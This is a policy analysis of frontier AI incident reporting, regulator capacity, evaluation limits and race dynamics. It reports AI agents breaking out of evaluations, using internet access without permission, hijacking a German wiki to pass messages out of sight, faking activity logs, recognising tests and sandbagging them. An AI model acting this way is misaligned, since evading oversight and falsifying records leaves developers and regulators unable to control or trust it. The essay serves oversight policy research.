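*OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) describes a technical report that OpenAI published on August 26. An internal team had seen agents using the internet without permission about a month before a monitoring tool alerted staff to suspicious activity on June 27. The employees on call decided the evaluation could continue. OpenAI acknowledged that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response.

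The starting point of a legal deadline therefore matters as much as its length. If a law had covered this breach and required notice within 72 hours, a deadline running from July 16 would have expired on July 19. A deadline running from the June alert would have expired on June 30, 11 days before the attack on Hugging Face began. But a rule that started the deadline at every alert would produce many reports of false alarms.

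Anthropic disclosed its first cases about a week after OpenAI. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), neither Anthropic nor the affected companies had noticed the breaches until that week. Anthropic told those companies on July 27, and had reported four cases by the end of September (Mascellino). *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) covers Meta's disclosure. In both Anthropic's and Meta's cases, a mistake involving an outside testing firm, Irregular, had given the models internet access.

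The German case took much longer to come out. *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (Seetharaman and Satter) reported that OpenAI's agents had taken over a programmers' wiki to exchange messages. In late August, outside researchers found more than 15,000 edits by AI agents there. OpenAI confirmed the incident on September 5 (The Next Web, *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*). A few days later, researchers said the agents had reached at least 12 more websites (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*).

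### Earlier cases

A hacker stole information from OpenAI in April 2023, and executives decided not to tell the public because the hacker had not reached customers' or partners' data. They believed the hacker had no link to a foreign government, and the company did not inform the FBI, according to New York Times reporting relayed by The Blaze.

Some developers have also been late to give governments access they had voluntarily promised. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, leading developers agreed to let governments test new models before release. Politico reported in April 2024 that only Google DeepMind had given Britain's AI Safety Institute anything close to this. Later in 2024, the institute did test new Anthropic and OpenAI models before their release.

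Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 but did not publish the accompanying safety information until about three weeks later. More recently, the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, accused OpenAI of failing to publish risk assessments as it had committed to do, including on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*).

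### Delay, narrowing and shading

A company can keep officials uninformed without lying. It can delay a report, choose a definition, threshold or model version that narrows its duties, or make accurate statements that leave a false impression.

The wiki is the best-documented case of delay. People familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials kept it secret for weeks while executives dealt with the aftermath of the Hugging Face incident. Four people said that attempts to widen the internal investigation met resistance, including from legal advisers. OpenAI called the claim about its legal team false. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website as a message* (Nolan, 2026) reports that two members of Congress had asked the company after the July breach whether it knew of similar cases, and that one of them says it refused to answer.

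OpenAI sent a report to the European Commission, which has a legal right to one in serious cases. But The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that the Commission would not say when it arrived. If OpenAI filed before September 4, EU law made the company disclose information that questions from Congress had not. Press coverage may have prompted the report if it was filed later.

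Google's late safety report is an example of narrowing. Google said it considered the March release of Gemini 2.5 Pro "experimental", although anyone could use the model. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex is a less clear case. OpenAI's safety framework required special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, and the Midas Project, a watchdog, said the company had released this model without them. OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" (Fortune, 2026). A company that writes its own rules can later choose the reading that suits it, even if it did not intend the ambiguity.

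Developers may report narrowly because the law itself requires little. An official from California's Office of Emergency Services told legislators that the Hugging Face breach "did not meet the threshold" for OpenAI to report it under SB 53, according to Mission Local. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that, because nobody was hurt, OpenAI would have had to report the breach only if its models had used deception in a way that showed materially increased catastrophic risk. Both parts of that test are open to argument, and a company would need to investigate before it could settle either.

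No public evidence proves that developers deliberately slanted their accounts of these incidents. OpenAI's response to the wiki story comes closest to such proof. A spokesperson said that the incident was unrelated to the Hugging Face breach and would not have belonged in a report on it. That may well be true, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI published nothing separate about the wiki. The company's later statement also left out when it had learned of the incident.

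An outside review can also mislead readers who overlook its limits. OpenAI let researchers from METR and Redwood Research examine the Hugging Face breach, but the review covered only June 26 to July 13, which excluded the first signs in May and a further compromise of OpenAI's own systems on July 19. The researchers also agreed not to assess how well the company had responded. They disclosed these limits, and OpenAI described the July 19 events in its own technical report. But an official who read only the review would know little about how the company handled the warnings.

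First accounts can also be incomplete because the company doesn't yet know the facts. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that both developers later found their incidents had gone further than they first reported. Officials can tell whether a company is honestly correcting its first account or had deliberately slanted it only if they can see what the company knew at the time.

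### What a company risks by reporting

In June 2026 the White House barred Anthropic from releasing models to people who were not US citizens and later told OpenAI to pause the release of more powerful models, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). OpenAI was still seeking the government's approval for its most powerful model when news of the second hacked account came out (Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026)). Sam Altman was in Washington that week to press for a quick launch (Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026)). A company seeking quick approval has an obvious reason to postpone bad news. OpenAI did disclose the breach before it had approval, but Hugging Face was already investigating, so OpenAI could hardly have kept the breach secret for long.

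Legislators also reacted within days. A press report on the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's website describes a "Kill Switch Act" that would let federal authorities halt AI models, and a bill for independent audits. Sponsors of the audit bill, the FRONTIER Act, had been drafting it since at least June, so it was not simply a punishment for being candid.

The legal consequences have been more serious. Alabama issued a subpoena in August, and 15 states demanded that OpenAI preserve evidence. California served its own subpoena around the start of October, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, and sued in November. Arnold and Llerena warn that under a voluntary system, companies that disclose information attract more scrutiny than those that don't. But according to CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack*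 (2026), California's suit concerns the lack of safeguards that the state says led to the hack. OpenAI would not have removed that liability by staying silent, and if the facts had come out later, it would have had to defend its silence as well.

The risk of leaks to rivals gives developers more reason to withhold news of a research breakthrough than news of an accident. To limit that risk, *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* suggests telling regulators first and the public after a short delay, and replacing exact amounts of computing power with normalised figures. If an index started at 100, a rise to 300 would show officials that AI-led research had tripled, but not how many chips the company owned.

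Fear of disclosure through freedom-of-information requests is a weaker excuse, at least in California. Under SB 53, the public can't obtain incident reports through records requests, and even legislators may see only redacted versions (CalMatters, 2025). The FRONTIER Act has a similar exemption.

Concern for its share price, or its valuation if it is still private, could give a developer reasons both to publicise its capabilities and to play them down. Investors may welcome faster research but worry about models that escape control. A company might therefore emphasise its speed to investors and its caution to regulators, without saying anything false to either. Officials should compare the two accounts. If managers tell investors that AI has transformed their research but their confidential summary reports no material change, officials can ask why the accounts differ.

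### Fines compared with revenue

Fines do little to offset these risks. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation, and California can fine up to the same amount for each violation, according to O'Melveny. Under the FRONTIER Act's fine of $1 million a day, a company that withheld a report for 90 days would owe $90 million. The European Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

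The table compares these maximums with one month's revenue at two companies. One has annual revenue of $5 billion, the minimum for the FRONTIER Act's top tier. The other has $50 billion, an illustrative figure for a leading developer.

| Penalty | Share of a month's revenue at $5 billion a year | Share of a month's revenue at $50 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| New York, first violation: $1 million | 0.24% | 0.02% |
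| FRONTIER Act, 90 days: $90 million | 22% | 2.2% |
| EU maximum: 3% of annual turnover | 36% | 36% |

The larger company would earn enough to cover New York's fine in about ten minutes and the 90-day federal fine in about 16 hours. Either company would take 11 days to cover the EU's maximum fine, because that fine grows with revenue.

A company would compare the fine with what it might lose by reporting. Suppose the larger company fears that a report will lead officials to delay a new product by 30 days, and the product would bring in 10% of its revenue. The delay would cost about $411 million. Even if the company were certain to pay the $90 million fine for not reporting, reporting would be cheaper only if the chance of a delay were below 22%. If it had only a 50% chance of getting caught, the chance of a delay would have to be below 11%.

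This calculation leaves out reputation, lawsuits and many employees' wish to do the right thing. It also treats a government delay only as a cost, when a delay might prevent a disaster that would cost the company far more. Still, the calculation suggests that a fixed fine won't persuade a company to report if it expects officials to intervene.

### Innocent explanations

OpenAI often runs several model tests at once, and four people told Reuters that this makes it hard for staff to monitor everything. The employees who answered the June alert may simply have misjudged it. Government testers have had similar trouble. Britain's AI Security Institute found that two models had taken 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its evaluations in July. Nolan reports that the institute is now building real-time monitoring to catch such behaviour earlier.

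Some incidents also fit no existing category. OpenAI called the wiki episode "misalignment" and said the industry had no standard for disclosing such cases. The Next Web takes this point seriously because the EU's code of practice sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but not harmless misbehaviour. Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) notes that there is no US federal standard either, so an employee who wanted to report the wiki episode promptly would have had no standard US procedure to follow.

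Security can justify a short public silence, because other attackers can exploit a flaw if a company publishes the details before it is fixed. Fortune (2026) relayed a list of eight things that OpenAI's first statement had left out, including how the model got in. Some of those omissions were sensible at the time. But security doesn't justify withholding the date of the breach, or keeping the details from a government agency that can protect them.

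A sudden rise in research speed would be harder to recognise than a break-in. Anthropic was unsure whether Claude Mythos Preview had crossed its threshold, and METR's estimates of the company's acceleration varied widely with the method. A careful team might want another month of data before telling anyone, and in a 30-day takeoff that delay would do as much damage as concealment.

### Reasons to report early

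Companies also benefit from being open. Hugging Face's chief executive publicly thanked OpenAI's team for its help and said he believed the company had meant no harm, and Irregular praised Anthropic's transparency. A developer that reports first can explain what happened before rivals and critics do.

A developer that discloses a breach may also gain influence over the rules. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August OpenAI asked the state to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed. The request would have been hard to take seriously if the company had still been hiding the breach. It could also help OpenAI in the market, since a reporting duty would apply to its competitors too.

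In 2026, the most effective pressure on developers to disclose incidents was the likelihood that someone else would reveal them. Hugging Face described the July attack before OpenAI did, a Modal executive revealed the second victim, and independent researchers found the wiki. An internal takeoff might have no victim and leave no trace on a public website. A company could expect to keep it secret for much longer, so its record on hacking incidents probably overstates how forthcoming it would be about its research.

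### Making honest reports more likely

Arnold and Llerena would let companies send a simple notice first and a full account once they have dealt with the problem. This would give a company less reason to wait until it was sure of the facts. The law should also require companies to correct an earlier statement within a few days of learning that it was wrong or incomplete.

A safe harbour could promise that regulators won't use a prompt and honest report as evidence for a fine. It should cover only the report, so a company would still be liable for harm it had caused. The company would also lose the protection if records showed that it had known about the capability for weeks before reporting it. Safe harbours work well against the fear of lawsuits but can't remove the fear of intervention, because officials must remain free to act on what they learn. Officials could reduce that fear by publishing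 a graduated list of responses, beginning with questions and requests for more data.

The law must also avoid rewarding companies for knowing less about their models. Under SB 53, a company can report less by assessing less, so Arnold and Llerena want minimum requirements for the assessments themselves.

Penalties for misleading statements would be the main defence against slanted reporting, though the existing state bans exempt reasonable statements made in good faith. Congress could extend the FRONTIER Act's ban on conveying "a false impression" to the confidential summaries. It could also set fines as a share of revenue, as the EU does. The EU's power to fine companies for incomplete information is especially useful because regulators don't have to prove intent to deceive.

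Even with strong penalties, a summary contains only what its author selects. State incident reports need to include little more than a date and a short description. Raw records would show when the first alert came, who saw it and what they decided. In OpenAI's case, an official who had the alert log could have asked in June why the test was continuing. The records need protection from both managers and models, since METR found that OpenAI's agents had faked parts of their activity logs. A company could send a copy of each day's logs to outside storage that neither its staff nor its models can change.

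Someone also has to check what companies report. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes SB 53 as a bargain in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify their claims. So far, California has relied more on trust than on verification. The chair of the Assembly's privacy committee said in August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying" with the law.

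Random checks would cost less than constant inspection. Suppose officials have a 10% chance each week of examining a company's research records, any check during a takeoff reveals it, and officials again need 20 days to understand the result and act. The table shows the chance that a check comes early enough.

| Length of takeoff | Weekly chances to catch it in time | Chance of warning in time |
|---|---|---|
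| 30 days | 1 | 10% |
| 60 days | 5 | 41% |
| 90 days | 10 | 65% |
| 180 days | 22 | 90% |

Random checks at this rate are therefore a poor way to detect a short takeoff in time. They are better at deterring false regular reports, because officials can also examine past weeks. A company that misreported every week for a year would have less than a 1% chance of escaping a check, provided it could not alter the old records.

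## Whether officials could understand the results in time

The examples so far give officials 5 days to understand a report and 15 to act on it. The government's handling of Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026 suggests that both figures are optimistic. That warning was unusually easy to understand because Anthropic volunteered it and published the evidence, and because it concerned hacking, in which several agencies already had specialists. The government still took almost two months to issue an order and almost four to finish the testing framework that the order called for.

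### From the first briefing to the August framework

Anthropic briefed CISA, the Commerce Department and senior officials before it announced the model on April 7, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree*. In Cyber Daily's *Anthropic co-founder confirms Trump admin was informed about Mythos AI model* (2026), Jack Clark explains that "the government has to know about this stuff". The exact date of the first briefing hasn't been widely reported, so the table measures delays from the announcement, which slightly understates them.

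| Date in 2026 | Step | Days after announcement |
|---|---|---|
| April 7 | Anthropic, having briefed officials, announces the model | 0 |
| April 17 | Anthropic's chief executive meets White House officials | 10 |
| May 5 | CAISI announces testing agreements with three more developers | 28 |
| May 7–8 | Anthropic briefs federal agencies' technology chiefs | 30 |
| May 21 | President Trump postpones an order on testing | 44 |
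| June 2 | Trump signs Executive Order 14409 | 56 |
| About June 10 | CISA gets full access to the model | About 64 |
| June 12 | The administration restricts two newer Anthropic models | 66 |
| August 1 | Deadline for the testing framework, which officials say they met | 116 |

Politics caused part of the delay. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reports that the White House was discussing using Mythos inside the government while other officials were trying to blacklist Anthropic. Anthropic and Trump officials met on April 17 as the administration sought wider access to the model, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026). In May, Trump put off the order hours before its signing was to be announced, CyberScoop reported.

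Knowledge of the model also spread slowly between agencies. Washington Technology's *Anthropic held cyberthreat briefings with agency CIOs last month* (2026) describes the May sessions, which focused on defending government systems. *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that a month later, agency technology leaders still had no clear direction on how to get or use the model. CISA had heard about Mythos before the public did, but *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that it got full access only in June. The agency learned from a briefing what Anthropic believed about the model, but could not fully check those claims without access.

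The August framework was still a draft when companies went to Washington to review it on August 4 (Forlini, 2026). According to 高 (2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, participants were still discussing whether they needed another meeting, and the White House had put no single official in charge.

### Faster responses

Officials would need less than the 116 days in a crisis, because a lasting policy takes longer to write than an emergency measure. By early May, the White House had opposed Anthropic's plan to give about 70 more organisations access to Mythos Preview. In late June, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a few trusted partners, and officials approved access case by case.

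The quickest response was the directive barring foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Associated Press's *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026) reports that the directive came ten days after Trump signed the June order. Anthropic had released Fable 5 earlier that month, so officials acted within two weeks of its launch.

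But officials may not have understood the model that quickly. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that CAISI seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, but that the results had little influence on the decision, which rival presidential advisers shaped. More than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives objected that Anthropic's models were "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* (Moon, 2026) reports that the government let Anthropic restore Mythos access for selected organisations about two weeks after the directive.

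In the rule for warning in time, *L* is the number of days officials need to understand a report. It has to include the time specialists take to explain their findings to whoever makes the decision. Otherwise the government may act quickly without basing its decision on the evidence.

### CAISI and its British counterpart

CAISI has some of the strongest technical staff in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work on OpenAI's models. But it is much smaller than Britain's AI Security Institute.

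| | CAISI | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | $10 million, or about $15 million this year with half of a two-year loan | Roughly $80–90 million |
| Staff | Less than a third of the UK institute's | More than three times CAISI's |
| Computing | Can test in classified environments through its agreements | Priority access to national AI computers |
| Pay | Under $200,000 for most federal staff | Up to about £145,000 in 2025 job advertisements |
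| Evaluations | More than 40 by May 2026 | More than 30 models by late 2025 |

The UK budget range comes from two comparisons. ABC News puts CAISI's $10 million at about an eighth of the British figure, while Transformer, which counts the loan, puts the ratio at slightly more than a sixth. The numbers of evaluations aren't directly comparable, because one model can go through several. Neither total shows how long a typical evaluation took.

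Transformer also notes that the safety documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. CAISI may have reported its findings privately, so this is weak evidence about the quality of its work. CAISI's funding is a clearer constraint. METR and Redwood Research's analysis of the OpenAI breach cost about $400,000, and CAISI's regular budget would cover only 25 such investigations a year if it paid for nothing else.

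Hiring more people could take a while. Defense One (2026) reports that the federal Tech Force, launched in December 2025 to recruit cyber talent, had hired only ten people by late May. CAISI has also struggled to keep a director. The White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, in April, four days into the job. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*).

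In June, administration officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out the new order, according to a Wall Street Journal account relayed in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, asked the White House to let CAISI publish where possible. His office's *CAISI Letter* (2026) argues that open findings help other researchers and show how Chinese models compare with American ones. The pause didn't stop confidential testing, so it may have had little direct effect on how fast CAISI works. But outside experts can no longer point out mistakes in CAISI's methods before officials have to rely on those methods in an emergency.

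Congress has considered giving CAISI more money. The draft Great American AI Act would have provided $100 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2029, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. A narrower bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would give CAISI a legal basis and $20 million. Transformer reports that House rules blocked attempts to add more. Even $100 million a year might not solve the staffing problem. Khan, of the Institute for Security and Technology, expects the main constraints at that level of funding to be salaries that compete with industry and the cost of classified computing, since running tests takes far less computing power than training a model.

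Khan also argues that a mandatory evaluation binds only "in proportion to CAISI's capacity". Suppose CAISI can evaluate two models a month, roughly its average if the 40 evaluations began with the first agreements in August 2024. If an internal takeoff raises developers' output from two important internal models a month to eight, CAISI will go from testing all of them to testing a quarter, although the law still requires a test for each one.

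### Why a test score is hard to interpret

A score depends on how much help the model gets. Better tools, more time and more computing power can all raise it, and so can repeated attempts. If a model has a chance *p* of completing a task, and its attempts are independent, then:

**chance of at least one success in *k* attempts = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k***

A model that completes 35% of tasks on the first attempt would complete about 73% within three attempts if the tasks were equally hard and a checker picked out the successes. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so the gain would usually be smaller, but a company could still double a score without improving the model much.

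Experts had a similar disagreement over Mythos. Stanislav Fort, founder of the security company AISLE, showed that eight much smaller models could detect a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that Anthropic had presented as a frontier discovery. Detecting one known flaw is easier than searching a whole operating system for unknown ones, so Fort's result doesn't show that the smaller models were as capable as Mythos. The Next Web concluded that Mythos's abilities were real but that its launch was partly "theatre". An official who saw only the headlines could not have told how large the advance was.

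Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes remarked that it was probably being tested. In 2024, Teun van der Weij and colleagues showed that models could follow instructions to do badly on tests of dangerous knowledge while keeping their scores on ordinary tests. A model that did this without instructions could make rapidly growing capabilities appear to have levelled off. Testers can compare the model's scores with its performance in the company's everyday work, where there are fewer signs of a test.

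Good tests also become less useful over time. Once several models score close to 100%, officials can't tell which is best, and widely shared questions end up in training data. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes a chemistry test whose 600 questions are kept private to keep them out of training data. The best models score about 67% on it. The test appeared 20 months after CAISI and the company Scale AI announced their partnership. A test of AI research skill that took this long to produce could be too easy by the time officials used it. Kelley's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026) reports that in July NIST announced a more general evaluation platform with exclusive data. The platform might make it quicker to replace old tests.

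There is no agreed test for self-improvement. Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI would develop one with developers' help and rely partly on measurements that developers supply. Khan warns that whoever defines this benchmark will in effect decide what counts as dangerous. Officials need the companies' expertise, but CAISI should write the final version of the test and check it on models whose abilities CAISI already knows.

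### A jump from 35% to 70%

Suppose a developer reports that its new internal model completes 70% of its research test tasks, while its best public model completes 35%. Officials would have to rule out several less alarming explanations before calling this a takeoff. The table gives rough guesses of how long that would take a small team with the company's cooperation.

| Question | Less alarming explanation | How to check | Days |
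|---|---|---|---|
| How many tasks were there? | The difference is partly chance | Get the result for each task | 1 |
| Did both models have the same tools and attempts? | The new model had more help | Rerun the old model with the new settings | 3 |
| Had the new model seen the tasks? | It remembered the answers | Run both models on unpublished tasks | 5 |
| Who judged success? | The grader was lenient, or the model tricked it | Read a sample of transcripts | 3 |
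| Did the old model do its best? | Its score was too low | Compare it with the model's everyday work | 3 |
| Has the company's research sped up? | People or computing power still limit the pace | Check the cost of reaching a fixed standard in training | 5 |
| Is the pace still rising? | This was a single improvement | Compare several successive versions | 5 |

With only 20 tasks, the true improvement could be anywhere from about 6 to 64 percentage points. With 200 tasks, the range narrows to between 26 and 44.

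The last question matters most because a takeoff is self-reinforcing, and officials can't tell that from one jump in capability. They need scores from at least three versions of the model to see whether the second improvement came faster than the first. If a new version appears every two weeks, collecting those scores from scratch takes four weeks. A team that already had the earlier scores could make the comparison the day the newest score arrived.

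The checks would take 25 days if done one after another. A larger team could do them in parallel in about five days, then spend a few more days resolving contradictions and briefing senior officials.

### Tripwires agreed in advance

Officials can act before they have answered every question. They and the developers could agree in advance on tripwires, which are measurements that trigger a preset response as soon as they cross a stated level. Most of the debate about what a number means would then happen before a decision was urgent.

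One candidate measure is the cost of training a small test model, as suggested above for resident officials. The table again assumes that algorithms normally become six times as efficient each year, and its responses are illustrative.

| Fall in cost over a month | Pace of progress | Agreed response |
|---|---|---|
| 14% | Normal | None |
| 26% | Twice normal | Daily data, and a meeting within 48 hours |
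| 45% | Four times normal | Government testers on site; no new permissions for AI agents |
| 70% | Eight times normal | A pause of up to ten days in new training runs |

CAISI could write the first two responses into its voluntary agreements. The pause would require a company's firm consent or a new law, and a named official or their deputy would have to be able to order it at any hour.

Weekly readings from five developers would produce 260 results a year. If 1% wrongly crossed the first line, officials would hold two or three unnecessary meetings. Waiting for a second reading would make false alarms rare, but would take a week that officials couldn't spare in a 30-day takeoff.

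This tripwire would miss most progress in reinforcement learning, and a company could improve its other models while neglecting the test model. Officials should therefore use several measures and revise them often. They would also need specialists on call to investigate what caused a change, since a tripwire can only show that one occurred.

AI tools could help those specialists get through the transcripts. If a person needed 10 minutes for each of the roughly 1,300 transcripts in the OpenAI investigation, reading them all would take 27 working days. A tool that picked out the most relevant tenth would cut this to less than three. The tool could miss important transcripts, so people should check a random sample of those it left out. They should also use a tool from another developer, because misses are more likely if the tool shares the blind spots of the model under investigation.

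### A realistic value for *L*

CAISI's evaluations of public models suggest its normal speed. In September 2025 it published a study of three DeepSeek models about 40 days after the newest one came out. That period includes writing and approval, and CAISI was under no emergency deadline. METR needed 11 weeks to examine Anthropic's data and estimate how much the company's research had accelerated, although it was developing the method as it went.

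For a surprising result about automated research, a realistic *L* today is therefore 30 days, and plausibly anywhere from three to six weeks. A standing team with earlier scores, unpublished tests and access to the model might need 10 days. The 5 days assumed in earlier examples would be realistic only if that team also had tripwires and had practised using them.

The table shows how many days a developer would have available to notice a takeoff if it then reported within 72 hours and officials took another 15 days to act.

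| Length of takeoff | *L* = 30 days (today) | *L* = 10 days (standing team) | *L* = 5 days (with tripwires) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | Too late | 2 | 7 |
| 60 days | 12 | 32 | 37 |
| 90 days | 42 | 62 | 67 |
| 180 days | 132 | 152 | 157 |

Quarterly summaries are less likely to give a timely warning. When *L* is 30 days instead of 5, their chance of doing so falls from 33% to 6% for a 60-day takeoff and from 67% to 39% for a 90-day one.

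Officials took 56 days to understand and act, from the Mythos announcement to the June order. At that pace, a takeoff shorter than 59 days would not leave enough time, even if the developer noticed it at once. Tripwires would also help here, because officials would already have chosen their response. If officials could understand the results in 5 days and act in another 5, a developer would have 17 days to notice a 30-day takeoff.

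## Whether early access would slow or speed a race

Early knowledge of an unreleased model could help a government slow a race between developers or countries. It could also speed up the race by convincing officials that the model is too valuable to let anyone else have first. Rival companies and governments may react to what officials decide.

### How early access could slow a race

A developer that thinks its rivals are close behind has a reason to cut safety tests short. It can't check how close they are, because rivals keep their best models secret. A government that could see every frontier developer's unreleased capabilities could ask them all to wait at the same time, so that none would fall behind by being careful.

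In June 2026, the White House restricted two Anthropic models and then asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. A source cited in Gold's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* said that OpenAI and the administration considered the new model "on par" with Anthropic's Mythos. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), the government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. If officials had known only about Anthropic's models, they would have held back one company while a close rival went ahead.

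Early access could also help protect models from theft. On September 8, the NSA (2026) and other agencies warned that Chinese companies were distilling American frontier models, which means training their own models on the outputs. Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique during talks in July. Distillation requires querying the model, so a foreign government that wanted an unreleased model would probably have to steal its weights. US agencies can help guard those weights only if they know the model exists.

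Knowing how far ahead its developers are would also help a government negotiate. *The IAEA Solution*, a theoretical paper on technology races, considers a pact in which the country that is behind agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the prize is large, the pact can prevent a race only if the gap between the two countries is neither very small nor very large. A leader that didn't know how large the gap was couldn't tell whether the offer was worth making.

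### How it could speed one up

A model that finds unknown software flaws is useful to a spy agency as soon as it works. A model that speeds up AI research could be much more useful. Officials who learned of such a model early might offer the developer money, chips and protection instead of asking it to slow down, and the military might want the model before safety testing had finished.

The Trump administration already treats AI as a contest. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* reports that Trump rejected an earlier draft of the June testing order because "we're leading China" and he didn't want to endanger the lead. His adviser David Sacks welcomed the final order's shorter access period because developers could comply "without delaying new model releases".

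Rivals could be alarmed without seeing a test result. Sudden export restrictions, new guards at a data centre or a run of classified briefings would suggest an important advance without revealing its size, and a nervous rival might assume the worst.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes the argument for racing as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side expects to do better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. The paper rejects this argument, partly because racing makes opponents more likely to race. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, judge that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". If they are right, a US government that responded to early access by racing could provoke the Chinese effort it feared.

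### Why information can raise risk

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple mathematical model of a race to develop the first powerful AI. It rests on these assumptions:

- Each of *n* teams has a capability *x*, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to µ.
- Each team chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow it down, so its score is *x* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins.
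- The winner's AI works safely with probability *s*. Otherwise it causes a disaster for everyone.
- A safe AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to the others, and a disaster is worth 0 to all. The number *e* measures enmity. If *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

When µ is large, skill mostly decides the race, and a team gains little by cutting corners.

In a race between two teams where µ is 2 and enmity is 1, both teams choose full safety if neither knows anyone's capability, including its own, so there is no disaster. If each team knows only its own capability, it sets its safety level *s* to half its capability *x*. A strong team is more careful because it expects to win anyway, while a weak team takes more risk to improve its chances.

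If both teams know both capabilities, the leader's choice of safety level, *s*, depends on its lead, Δ. The second team can win only by setting its own safety level at least Δ below the leader's, which would give it a payoff of about *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − *e*)*s*, where *e* is the level of enmity. Overtaking is therefore not worthwhile as long as *s* is no higher than Δ/*e*. When *e* is 1, the leader can set *s* no higher than Δ without making overtaking worthwhile.

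The next table shows the chance of disaster when the leader's capability is 1.5.

| Second team's capability | Each team knows only its own capability | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 (close behind) | 25% | 60% |
| 0.3 (far behind) | 25% | 0 |

Information about the teams' capabilities makes the race safer when the teams are far apart and more dangerous when they are close. The overall risk is the average over every possible pair of capabilities, and it also depends on the enmity between the teams and on how much skill matters.

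| Enmity (*e*) | Range of skill (µ) | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 1.3% | 9.7% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 56% | 42% |

In the middle row, a team that knows only its own capability takes risks only if it is weak, so the winner will have taken risks only if both teams are weak. When both teams know both capabilities, the winner takes risks whenever the teams are close in capability, which is much more likely than both being weak. In the last row, where there is less enmity and a narrower range of skill, sharing information reduces the risk.

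The model does not include a government that tests developers. If each team stood for a country, early access would move its government from knowing nothing to knowing its own side's capability, and the risk in the first row would rise from 0 to 33%. However, developers already know roughly how capable their AI systems are and can race whether or not officials are watching, so this is a poor argument for keeping officials ignorant. The model is more useful as a warning about leaks, because once officials have test results, a foreign government has one more place to steal them from. But Armstrong and colleagues also accept that secrecy can undermine trust and make agreements harder to reach.

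### When luck matters too

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let luck play a part in a race between two states:

**chance that the state with the higher score wins = 1 / (1 + exp(−*m* × lead))**

Here *m* is the race's decisiveness. A lead of 0.5 gives a 62% chance of winning if *m* is 1 and a 95% chance if *m* is 6. As *m* grows without limit, the results approach those of the earlier model.

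In the main example, where µ is 1.44 and enmity is 0.9, sharing information about capabilities makes the race safer if *m* is below 6 and more dangerous if *m* is above 6. When luck matters more, cutting corners helps less, and states grow more cautious faster if they can see each other's position. If they can't, a state that knows it is weak is still tempted to gamble. As in the earlier model, the race is never more dangerous when states know nothing about capabilities than when each knows only its own.

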